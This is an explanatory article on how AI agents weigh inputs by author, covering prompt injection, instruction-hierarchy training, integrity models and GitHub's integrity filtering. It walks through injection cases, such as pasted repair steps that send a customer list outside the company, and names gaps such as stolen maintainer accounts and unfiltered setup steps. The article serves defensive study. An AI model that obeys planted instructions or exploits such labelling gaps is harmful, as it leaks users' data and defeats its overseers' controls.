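# Trusting AI Agent Inputs by Author: How It Works and How Insiders Defeat It

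## Why AI agents sort their inputs by author

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as send email, edit code, query a database or move money. To do these things it has to read, and much of what it reads comes from people other than the one it is working for. Many organisations therefore have their agents trust a text more or less depending on its author, meaning the person, program or account recorded as having written it. Such an agent gives more weight to text from an administrator than from a user, from an employee than from an outsider, and from a software maintainer than from a stranger.

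An employee in accounts might ask the company's AI agent to repair a monthly invoice export that has stopped working. The agent would then have six texts from nearly as many authors: a system prompt containing standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, the employee's request, an email thread with the software vendor, a help-desk ticket, an error log that one of its tools has just returned, and notes it saved during earlier jobs (its memory).

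The software around the model joins all six into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Headings and markers can show where one text stops and the next begins, but those are tokens too. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* likewise says that no mechanism exists to mark which tokens have the privilege of giving orders.

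### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input to make the agent follow it against the wishes of the person it serves. Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside showed that a model told to translate a sentence would obey the sentence instead. Developers were building products by combining their own instructions with whatever a user typed, and Willison compared this to SQL injection, where a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

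Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input arrives, so the input can never become part of it. Willison hoped for something similar for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the obstacle is the lack of a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

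An attacker can type malicious instructions into an agent, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the agent and instead leaves the instructions somewhere it will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and listed the ways to deliver it. One of them doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the attacker gets an honest user to copy text from a hostile site and paste it into the agent.

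Suppose that happens to the employee in accounts. A web search turns up what looks like the vendor's support page, with steps for repairing the export. The employee pastes the steps into a message to the agent and says the steps should fix the problem. One step, which the employee has not read closely, sends a copy of the customer list to an address outside the company. The message is sincere and comes from a real employee's account.

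Successful attacks on this pattern seem to be uncommon so far, or at least seldom reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that few incidents have been recorded, even though practitioners polled by OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk of language-model applications for the third year running.

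### Why looking for hostile wording failed

The natural first defence is to detect attacks in the text itself. A filter can block known phrases, a second model can classify each input as safe or hostile, or developers can train the agent's own model to recognise trickery. Phrase filters are the weakest of these because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. Classifiers and training looked much better for a while, and their developers reported attack success rates close to zero.

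Those rates came from fixed lists of attacks, most of them older than the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden output), against attacks that adapt. A program proposed a text, revised it based on the defence's response and tried again. Attack success rose above 90% against most of the twelve. It rose from about 1% with the fixed attacks to over 95% against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. Against a model trained specifically to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four stand-alone detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

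In the detector tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score after every try, which real attackers often can't. But on a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants in an online competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

The winning texts were hard to detect because many contained nothing openly hostile. They presented the attacker's action as a prerequisite for the user's task or as company policy. The planted step in the accounts example is similarly presented as one of several instructions in a repair procedure, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of legitimate office mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attackers with few resources.

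Models have improved since. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 worked. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

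In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used sixteen AI agents to attack models in 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in one scenario each.

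The set-up made the attack easier in two ways. The team switched off the defences that Google normally runs around Gemini, and the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so a model's general tendency to avoid doing damage did little to protect it. The strength of the attacking model also mattered a great deal. The swarm that broke Gemini 4 Argon ran on the same model, while swarms built on three weaker Gemini models made no progress against it in their first 150 tries. Attackers can therefore counter improvements in the target model by using a better model themselves.

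Two other studies found defences that kept working under adaptive attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. In one set-up, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones, while some defences built into the surrounding system still worked. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked replies before they were sent let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Catching a secret in a reply is easier than deciding whether a payment is proper, so that result will not carry over to everything an agent does.

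All this is a reason to judge text by its source. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until a detector passes it. It is harder for the attacker to choose which account sends a message or which web address supplies a passage, and software can record either one without interpreting the text.

The record of who wrote each input has to stay outside the text, however, because an attacker can write anything the model might read as evidence of authorship. Spotlighting, one of the twelve beaten defences, marked which passages the model should trust, and adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. The attacks that beat another of the defences imitated system-level instructions.

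### Four questions behind one label

A trust label marks how far an agent may rely on a text. Authorship-based schemes set the label according to who wrote the text, then use authorship to settle three separate questions: whether the author may give the agent orders, whether the text is true, and whether acting on it is safe. For most messages the answers to all four questions agree, so the shortcut usually works, but they differ for the accounts message.

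The employee wrote the covering sentence, and an unknown person wrote the repair steps. The mail system has only one sender field, which contains the employee's name.

Only a principal, a party whose instructions the agent is meant to act on, may give it orders. The employee is a principal, at least for invoice exports. The web page's author is not, and should not become one because the employee pasted the page into a message. What the employee meant by pasting it is less clear. "These should fix it" could be an order to carry out every step or a suggestion to look at them, and a competent human assistant would probably ask which.

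The employee honestly believes that the steps repair the export, but that belief is rather weak evidence that they do, because the employee only skimmed the web page describing them.

Whether a request is safe to act on depends much more on the action than on who asks for it. Sending the customer list to an unknown address would be a bad idea even if the finance director had asked for it in person.

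*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, similarly separates what an agent believes, what it then plans and what the system permits. It proposes allowing an action only when (T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ, where T_B is the trust due to the agent's information, T_I the trust due to its plan, R the damage the action could do, and θ a safety margin that depends on the setting. There is no agreed way to measure the two trust terms, so the formula is more useful as a reminder than as a calculation. Knowing who wrote a text helps to estimate T_B but doesn't change R, because deleting a database does the same damage whether an administrator or a stranger requests it.

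### Ideas from older computer security

Sorting information by trustworthiness is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, gave each program and piece of data an integrity level, which ranked how much it was trusted. A system has integrity in this sense if it behaves as its makers intended, whether or not that behaviour is good. The report also distinguished direct tampering from indirect tampering, in which a program is harmed by using data that someone else has corrupted. Guarding against indirect tampering requires knowing, at each access, the data's original source and the path it took. For the pasted steps, the source is the web page and the path runs through the employee's clipboard, which the company's systems probably don't record.

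Biba's two rules limit what a program at level i(s) may do with data at level i(o). In the strict version, the program may read the data only if i(s) ≤ i(o) and may change it only if i(o) ≤ i(s), which people remember as "no read down, no write up". Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, singles out this version as the one with lasting influence. An agent under the strict reading rule could never open outside mail, so Narisetty and colleagues apply a softer rule that Biba also described, the low-water mark. The agent may read anything, but its level then falls to the lower of i(s) and i(o), and at the lower level it may no longer take actions reserved for trusted text.

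In the accounts example, how well this works depends on how the system labels the pasted steps. If it labels them as web text, the agent's integrity level drops when it reads them, and it cannot send the customer list. If repairing the export also counts as a trusted action, the agent cannot do that either until someone with authority approves the steps, which is called endorsement. If the system instead labels the whole message as the employee's, the agent's level stays high, and it can send the list while obeying both rules. The second labelling is more common. Narisetty and colleagues say the field usually assumes that the system prompt and the user's own input have high integrity and everything else has none. They warn that these labels are wrong from the start when a user pastes in hostile text.

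To enforce its rules, the MITRE report used a reference monitor, a component that decides whether each program may have each access it requests. Every access must go through the monitor, nobody unauthorised can be able to alter it, and its makers must be able to prove that it applies the policy correctly. For an agent, the monitor is a small program between the model and its tools that checks every tool call, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with a small open-weight model. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one data point, with a weak model and a single hand-made attack. A monitor also enforces only the policy it has, so if the policy lets employees' messages trigger outgoing mail, an employee's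 message can still get the customer list sent out.

The failure in the accounts example also has an older name, the confused deputy problem: someone gets a program to use permissions that they themselves lack. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information. This happened even though no line of the compiler's code was wrong, because the compiler held authority from both the user and the system and had no way to specify which it was using for each job. An agent that holds the company's mail permissions while following steps from a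 web page is in the same position. Hardy could fix the compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is close to Biba's low-water mark, and applying either one requires knowing whose text the model is processing.

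### Three common ways of sorting

Three schemes are common. The first ranks text by its position in the prompt, with the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above web pages and tool results. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* reports that some developers have built such rankings, called instruction hierarchies, into their models.

Another approach sorts authors by whether they are inside or outside the organisation, typically using their account or email address. The same brief suggests that one way to limit the damage from injected email is to have an agent process mail only from trusted senders.

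Software projects base trust on a person's role in the repository, the shared store of a project's code and discussions. Maintainers, who can change the code, rank above occasional contributors, who rank above strangers. GitHub offers a filter for agents based on a similar ranking.

The accounts message gets through the first two because its pasted steps sit in the user's part of the prompt and arrive from an inside address. A similar message gets through the third when a repository maintainer copies a stranger's bug report into a comment, because the agent finds the stranger's text under the maintainer's name.

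## How models are taught to rank administrators, users and tools

Ranking text by its position in the prompt works only if the model follows the ranking. The markers that show each message's role, such as system, user or tool, are only tokens, so the model has to learn in training to give text after one marker priority over text after another.

### The first training method

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI published the first training method of this kind in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every stranger's program with full privileges. They ranked the system message, which the application's developer writes, highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier output and tool results.

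Rank matters most when instructions conflict, so the team distinguished aligned from misaligned instructions. An aligned instruction fits the purpose of the higher-ranked instructions, as when a customer asks a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction opposes that purpose or is unrelated to it, as when the customer tells the chatbot to become a gardening adviser. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

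To make aligned examples, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. The team placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request were in the system message. For misaligned examples, the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The team also trained an attacking model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when they confused the browsing model. The browsing model then learned to answer as it would have without the planted instructions.

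Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer. The model was up to 63% more robust than a copy trained without the hierarchy examples, with the largest gain in keeping its system prompt secret. The team deliberately left jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training data, but robustness to attacks missing from that data still rose by up to 34%. Just describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. The main drawback was that the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

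The method treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That rule is safe for a chatbot that looks up sports scores, but an agent repairing an invoice export may well need to follow the steps in the vendor's manual. The team also advised developers of tools such as summarisers to put the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message. This is safe in a summariser, which can treat everything in the user message as material to summarise, but in a general assistant it would give the third-party text the same rank as the user's own instructions.

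### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has since refined the ranking in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root and system rules are mostly prohibitions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that neither developers nor users can override them. An organisation that builds its own agent writes at the developer level, so its administrators rank above its users but below OpenAI. Guidelines come last because they are only defaults, so a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, despite a default against abuse.

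Tool results, attached files and quoted passages have no authority by default, no matter whose message they appear in. The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority tells it to follow them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, also gives the rules for conflicts between instructions at the same level. An explicit instruction overrides an implied one, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, a later instruction overrides an earlier one.

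These rules have an awkward result when the accounts employee pastes repair steps from a web page. The steps are information if the employee puts them in quotation marks, but without the marks nothing separates them from the employee's own words, so they have a user's authority. Even with quotation marks, adding "these should fix it" might amount to telling the agent to follow the steps.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks parties more than message types. Claude takes instructions from three principals, and should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users. It should treat instructions in a shared email, a search result or a tool's output as information, not as orders. As with OpenAI's rules, the model must therefore distinguish the user's own words from text the user has passed on.

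### How well models keep the ranking

Early results were poor. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering only in English or only in French. They put one requirement in the system message and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them. This made 1,200 tests, which a program scored.

The six models met a single requirement in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When two requirements conflicted, the models followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, averaged over several layouts. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Adding a sentence telling GPT-4o to always follow the system message raised its rate to 63.8% on the simplest prompts, still far too low for a security rule. None of these messages was an attack. The models are old now, though, and developers have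 put a lot of work into the problem since.

OpenAI's more recent method is in Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. They define the ranking as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
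- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none is

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's request. If the user instead asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both and should do so.

Read literally, the procedure has a gap because it ignores a low-ranked instruction only when that instruction conflicts with a higher one. In the accounts example, nobody has told the agent not to email the customer list, so the agent would have to follow an instruction in a tool result to send it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by counting irrelevant instructions as misaligned, and the Model Spec avoids it by giving tool results no authority.

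Guo and colleagues wrote simple training tasks, each with a high-ranked rule, a blank space for a lower-ranked message and a short Python program to check the reply. A rule might ban a particular word or require valid JSON, a standard data format. An attacking model filled in the blank, tested its message on the model being trained and revised it based on the score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that passed the check. Checking replies with a program made it harder for the trained model to earn rewards without following the rule.

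A model can also earn rewards by refusing everything that looks suspicious. The team therefore added harmless requests made to look like forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the helpfulness score on sensitive requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The full training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. It also improved the model's score on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test from 0.44 to 1.00, although that test used a fixed set of attacks. For a harder test, the team offered bounties to 127 people, who could refine their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check for violations in each reply lowered the rate to 7.1%.

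The training raised scores for conflicts between user and developer from 0.83 to 0.95, but scores for conflicts between developer and system stayed at 0.86. An organisation's administrators write at the developer level, so the training did much more to hold users to the administrators' rules than to hold administrators to the provider's. Quality in ordinary chat fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 0.71 to 0.66.

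### More ranks than models can handle

Four or five levels are too few for many organisations. A group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, but the standard format labels all their messages "user". In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can follow finer distinctions if the prompt gives each instruction a numbered privilege level. Half of their 853 tasks were small programming problems with up to twelve ranked instructions about style, such as how far to indent a line. To pass, the model had to solve the problem and follow the highest-ranked instruction whenever instructions conflicted.

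The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, even though OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The comparison is a bit unfair because one mistake fails a whole task, but Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks of the tasks that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. In a more controlled experiment, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model, when levels and conflicts were added but the number of instructions to obey stayed the same.

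More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the privilege numbers slightly without changing their order. This should make no difference, but it changed the outcome on at least 8% of tasks for five of the six models tested. An administrator who renumbered the ranks could therefore change what an agent does without changing who outranks whom.

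These models date from early 2026, and their developers had not trained them for so many levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training for five levels and reports that no earlier published method went beyond three or four. It treats the rule that tool output cannot override the platform's safety rules as a case of Biba's "no write up". *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) makes training pairs from two competing text-editing instructions by running a Python program for each. Programs make such examples easy to produce, but the method trains on only two levels, system and user.

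### Markers, style and stated sources

The scores above don't show why a model ignores a planted instruction. It may be responding to the marker that identifies the text as tool output, or to the text's resemblance to a familiar kind of attack. The difference matters because an attacker can invent a new kind of attack but usually can't change the marker.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to name the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same, only the markers could affect the result. They then ran the classifier on real users' messages wrapped in tool markers. If the markers alone determined how the model represented a role, these messages should have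 registered as tool output. In all four models tested, they registered as 76% to 88% user and at most 20% tool.

Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted command stayed the same and only the surrounding text varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. This is only a correlation, but another experiment suggests that style is a cause. When the team reworded hostile passages to remove their resemblance to a trusted role without changing their argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

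Text in a system prompt registered less as system text the further it was from the start, and adding system markers made no difference. An administrator's rule near the end of a long system prompt may therefore influence the model less than one at the top.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mostly by memorising attacks. Guo and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since training on simple formatting rules also helped against kinds of attack not in the training data. Running the classifiers on a model before and after such training could help settle the question. So far, researchers have run them only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are fairly small by current standards.

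A written statement of where a text came from has some effect on what models do. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 450 tasks in which the agent had to choose its next action. The study added a note to the prompt and changed only the note's stated source, from trusted to untrusted. This changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the note opposed the correct action, and in 1.7% when the note supported it.

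When the note was misleading, the untrusted label changed a wrong action to a right one in 4.0% of cases and a right action to a wrong one in 1.2%. The label reduced the note's influence but didn't eliminate it. A misleading note lowered the model's score for the correct action (in log-odds) by 1.10 when marked as untrusted and by 2.08 when marked as trusted.

Better evidence can hide that influence, so a test that checks only the agent's first answer can miss it. In one task, the user had approved two bags for a flight, but an old saved preference was for four. The agent chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the user's approval, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two.

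Telling the models which sources they could rely on cut the rate of errors caused by untrusted notes from 14.9% to 9.5%. Two of the five models accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and one did not improve. The researchers deliberately filled these tasks with misleading material, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

### Building origin into the prompt or the model

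A developer can mark the source of a command in the prompt to try to make it harder for the model to miss. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* for an agent that operates a phone from screenshots. They marked the user's command as authorised and told the agent to treat everything else on the screen as untrusted. The share of attacks that took over the agent's plan fell from 75% to 7.1% for openly harmful instructions, and from 62.5% to 12.5% for harmless-looking ones.

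The effect of the marking is hard to judge from these figures. The starting rate for harmless-looking instructions is 93.8% in the main results, not 62.5%, and there were only 40 test cases. The defence also included a statement to the agent that any instructions in the screenshot came from an attacker. That information may account for much of the improvement, and an agent in normal use wouldn't have it.

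In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) change the model itself, giving every token one of four origin labels: operator, model, user or untrusted source. The application assigns the labels, which reach the model separately from the text, so nothing an attacker writes can alter them.

The labels take effect in two places. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the new design adds a learned set of numbers for the token's origin. The model then uses attention to work out how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. The score for token i drawing on token j normally depends only on their content. Here it gains an extra term:

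aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first part is the usual content score, in which q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens and d is the length of those vectors. B is a small table indexed by the two tokens' origins, r. Its entries start at zero, except for the two that apply when the user's text or the model's own output draws on untrusted text. Those two start at a large negative number, which almost entirely blocks the connection.

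With Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, attacks succeeded at most 0.03% of the time on three kinds of test absent from the training data. The same training without the new parts left success rates between 0.3% and 8.6%. Attackers with full access to the model's internals succeeded less than 2% of the time. When the team set the table B to zero in the finished model, attack success rose to between 68% and 90%, so the blocked connection provided nearly all the protection.

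The training examples were easier than real cases. In each one, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, and the document around it had the user's label. On a real web page, the hostile sentence and the useful ones would share one label. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text labelled untrusted as firmly as it suppresses attacks. They checked usefulness by comparing answers to ordinary requests, where two of the three larger models held up well and the third got worse. They did not test whether an agent could still use a web page labelled untrusted.

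The accounts agent would face the same choice as under Biba's low-water mark. Labeling the repair steps untrusted would keep them from doing much harm, but also from helping much to repair the export.

### Hostile text with a high rank

Even if a model never broke the ranking, the pasted steps would still have the employee's rank, and the model would send the list unless a higher rule prohibited it. The training methods and tests above take the ranks as given. Zhang and colleagues let whoever builds the application assign privileges, and the four-label design depends on the application to label each token correctly.

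The more reliably a model obeys privileged text, the more dangerous a wrong label becomes. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text with a privileged marker more influence over the model, so a mistake in assigning the marker directly affects the model's behaviour. A model that follows the ranking unreliably might sometimes ignore a hostile instruction in its system prompt, much as the models in *Control Illusion* ignored harmless ones. A perfectly trained model would follow it every time, except for the few things its provider prohibits outright. If the employee in accounts noticed and told the agent to stop, the agent would carry on, because the system prompt outranks the user.

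## How software turns authorship into a trust level

Training can only teach a model to respect ranks that something else has assigned. In a deployed agent, ordinary software usually assigns them by looking up who posted a text, applying a few rules and attaching a trust label before the model reads it. The clearest working example is integrity filtering in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which launched in 2026 and runs AI agents in code repositories.

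Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, comment on other people's issues, or propose a code change by opening a pull request. A pull request contains one or more commits (saved edits), which become part of the project when a maintainer merges them into the main branch. An agentic workflow starts an agent in response to events like these, for instance to sort new issues or review a pull request.

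The agent reads GitHub through a gateway, a program that passes on the agent's tool calls and returns the results. According to GitHub's reference documentation, the gateway works out an integrity level for every item in a result and removes the items below the workflow's minimum, so the model receives only the rest. Each removal goes into a log, which maintainers can check when deciding whether the minimum is too strict.

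### The five levels

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within the repository itself; everything in a private repository; known bots; accounts on the workflow's trusted list |
| unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
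| none | Everything else, including items by people with no history on the project |
| blocked | Items by accounts on the workflow's blocked list |

A workflow can set its minimum to any of the top four levels. Even a minimum of none keeps out blocked accounts.

Most of these levels come from the author association, a GitHub field that records how the author of an issue, pull request or comment is connected to the repository. The member category covers everyone in the organisation that owns the repository, so at a large company thousands of employees may count as approved on a public project whose code they have no permission to change. The unapproved level includes first-time contributors, so it is easy to reach.

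Pull requests from within the repository count as approved because making one requires push access, which is permission to upload changes. A stranger has to work in a fork, a separate copy of the repository, and pull requests from forks don't automatically count as approved.

The merged level is a form of endorsement, since a maintainer had to accept the change, and it doesn't depend on the author. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, traces trust in the whole scheme to endorsements by maintainers.

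GitHub Next suggests a minimum level of `merged` for agents that review or restructure code, `approved` for agents that write documentation, and `unapproved` for agents that sort incoming issues. GitHub suggests `none` for spam detection, provided someone reviews the output before it takes effect. Sorting strangers' reports is one of the more useful jobs an agent can do for a busy project, and it needs one of the lowest settings.

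### Exceptions, and which one wins

Maintainers can override the level of a particular account or item. Some overrides use GitHub's own labels, the coloured tags such as "bug" that people attach to issues. A workflow can name certain tags as approval labels and others as refusal labels. The gateway starts from the item's base level and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is blocked.
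2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is approved or the base level, whichever is higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is approved or the base level, whichever is higher.
5. Otherwise the base level stands.

Maintainers can also turn on emoji reactions to do the same thing faster. A thumbs-up or heart from an account at the approved level or above raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it, by default to none. GitHub's five rules leave out reactions. GitHub Next gives a different order that includes them but leaves out refusal labels. It starts with the author association, then applies the trusted list, approval labels, approving reactions, disapproving reactions and the blocked list, with the last two overriding whatever came before.

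The two versions agree where they overlap, but neither specifies what happens to an issue with both a refusal label and a thumbs-up. They also describe disapproval differently. GitHub Next says a thumbs-down caps the item's level, while GitHub's reference says it sets the level. The result is the same if the disapproval level is left at its default of none, but one of GitHub's examples changes it to unapproved. Under a literal reading of the reference, a maintainer's thumbs-down would then raise a stranger's issue from none to unapproved.

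The workflow can set a minimum level for the person who reacts, but not for the person who applies a label, so the protection for labels depends on the repository's rules about who may apply them. One of GitHub Next's examples uses "triaged" as an approval label. If a project's bot added that label automatically, it would approve strangers' text that no maintainer had read.

### Four items worked through

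Suppose a public project runs an agent with a minimum of approved.

A stranger opens an issue, and a maintainer reads it and adds an approval label. The issue's base level is none. The stranger is on neither list and the issue has no refusal label, so rule 4 raises the level to approved, and the agent reads the issue. The scheme is working as intended, because someone with authority has read and accepted this particular text.

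Next, a thief takes over a maintainer's account and posts a comment. The comment's base level is approved and no exception applies, so the agent reads it. GitHub Next acknowledges that the workflows will still label malicious comments from a compromised maintainer's account as approved. The check compares the account's role with a list of roles, and the stolen account still has the maintainer's role. A security team can add the account to a blocked list shared by every workflow in the organisation, but only after somebody notices the theft.

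An outsider's commit starts below the "approved" trust level, and the agent can't see it while it waits for review in a fork. Once a maintainer merges it, it moves to "merged", the highest level, and even the strictest workflow lets the agent read it. The maintainer presumably checked that the code worked and did no harm, which is different from checking whether a comment in it might steer an agent. The pull request also moves to "merged", and this seems to include the description the outsider wrote.

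Finally, a contractor on the trusted list opens an issue, and a maintainer gives it a refusal label because it needs a security review. The trusted list would raise the issue to approved, but rule 2 comes first and sets it to none. The agent doesn't receive the issue, but a spam-detection workflow with a minimum of none still would, because a refusal label lowers an item's trust level without blocking the item.

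This last case has a gap, because a workflow can run setup steps before the agent starts, and a separate proxy filters what they fetch from GitHub. The proxy applies the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, but not the blocked list, the trusted list or the two kinds of label. If the contractor is also a collaborator, the issue's base level is approved, so a setup step can fetch it despite the refusal label. If that step saves the text to a file and the agent opens the file, the agent will read an issue that a maintainer had withheld. A comment from the stolen account could get through the same way, even after the security team blocked the account.

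### The rules for reading and writing

Underneath the levels is a more general method called decentralised information flow control. Each agent and each piece of data has two sets of tags. Secrecy tags record where data came from, such as a particular private repository. Integrity tags record how trustworthy it is. Write S(a) and I(a) for the agent's secrecy and integrity tags, and S(o) and I(o) for those of the object it wants to use. GitHub Next's rules are then:

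- The agent may read the object if S(o) ⊆ S(a) and I(o) ⊇ I(a).
- The agent may write to the object if S(a) ⊆ S(o) and I(o) ⊆ I(a).

When the agent reads, I(a) is the minimum level that the workflow requires. If that minimum is "approved", the agent can read only items with the approved tag. A stranger's issue lacks the tag, so the agent can't read it. For a higher level to satisfy a lower minimum, a merged item must have the approved tag as well as the merged tag, so that the agent can read it too.

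The integrity halves of these rules are Biba's strict policy, "no read down, no write up", expressed with sets instead of numbers. The gateway makes the policy more practical by filtering. If an agent requests a discussion with thirty comments and two have too low an integrity level, it gets the other twenty-eight instead of an error. Because the agent never receives the low-integrity text, its own level never needs to fall, as it would under the low-water-mark policy.

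The secrecy halves are meant to prevent leaks. An agent that reads a private repository picks up that repository's tag, and the writing rule then forbids it from posting a public comment, which lacks the tag. However, GitHub Next says the workflows track secrecy but don't yet enforce it. Integrity filtering therefore can't stop an agent from copying private text into a public place.

GitHub splits the work between two components. A guard built for GitHub's data reads each item's details and assigns the tags. A reference monitor then compares the sets without any information about what the tags mean. To connect another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, developers write a new guard without changing the monitor. This keeps the monitor small, which makes it easier to prove correct, as the MITRE report required. But the monitor can't detect a guard's mistakes, so if the guard gives a hostile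 comment the approved tag, the monitor lets it through.

### Public and private repositories

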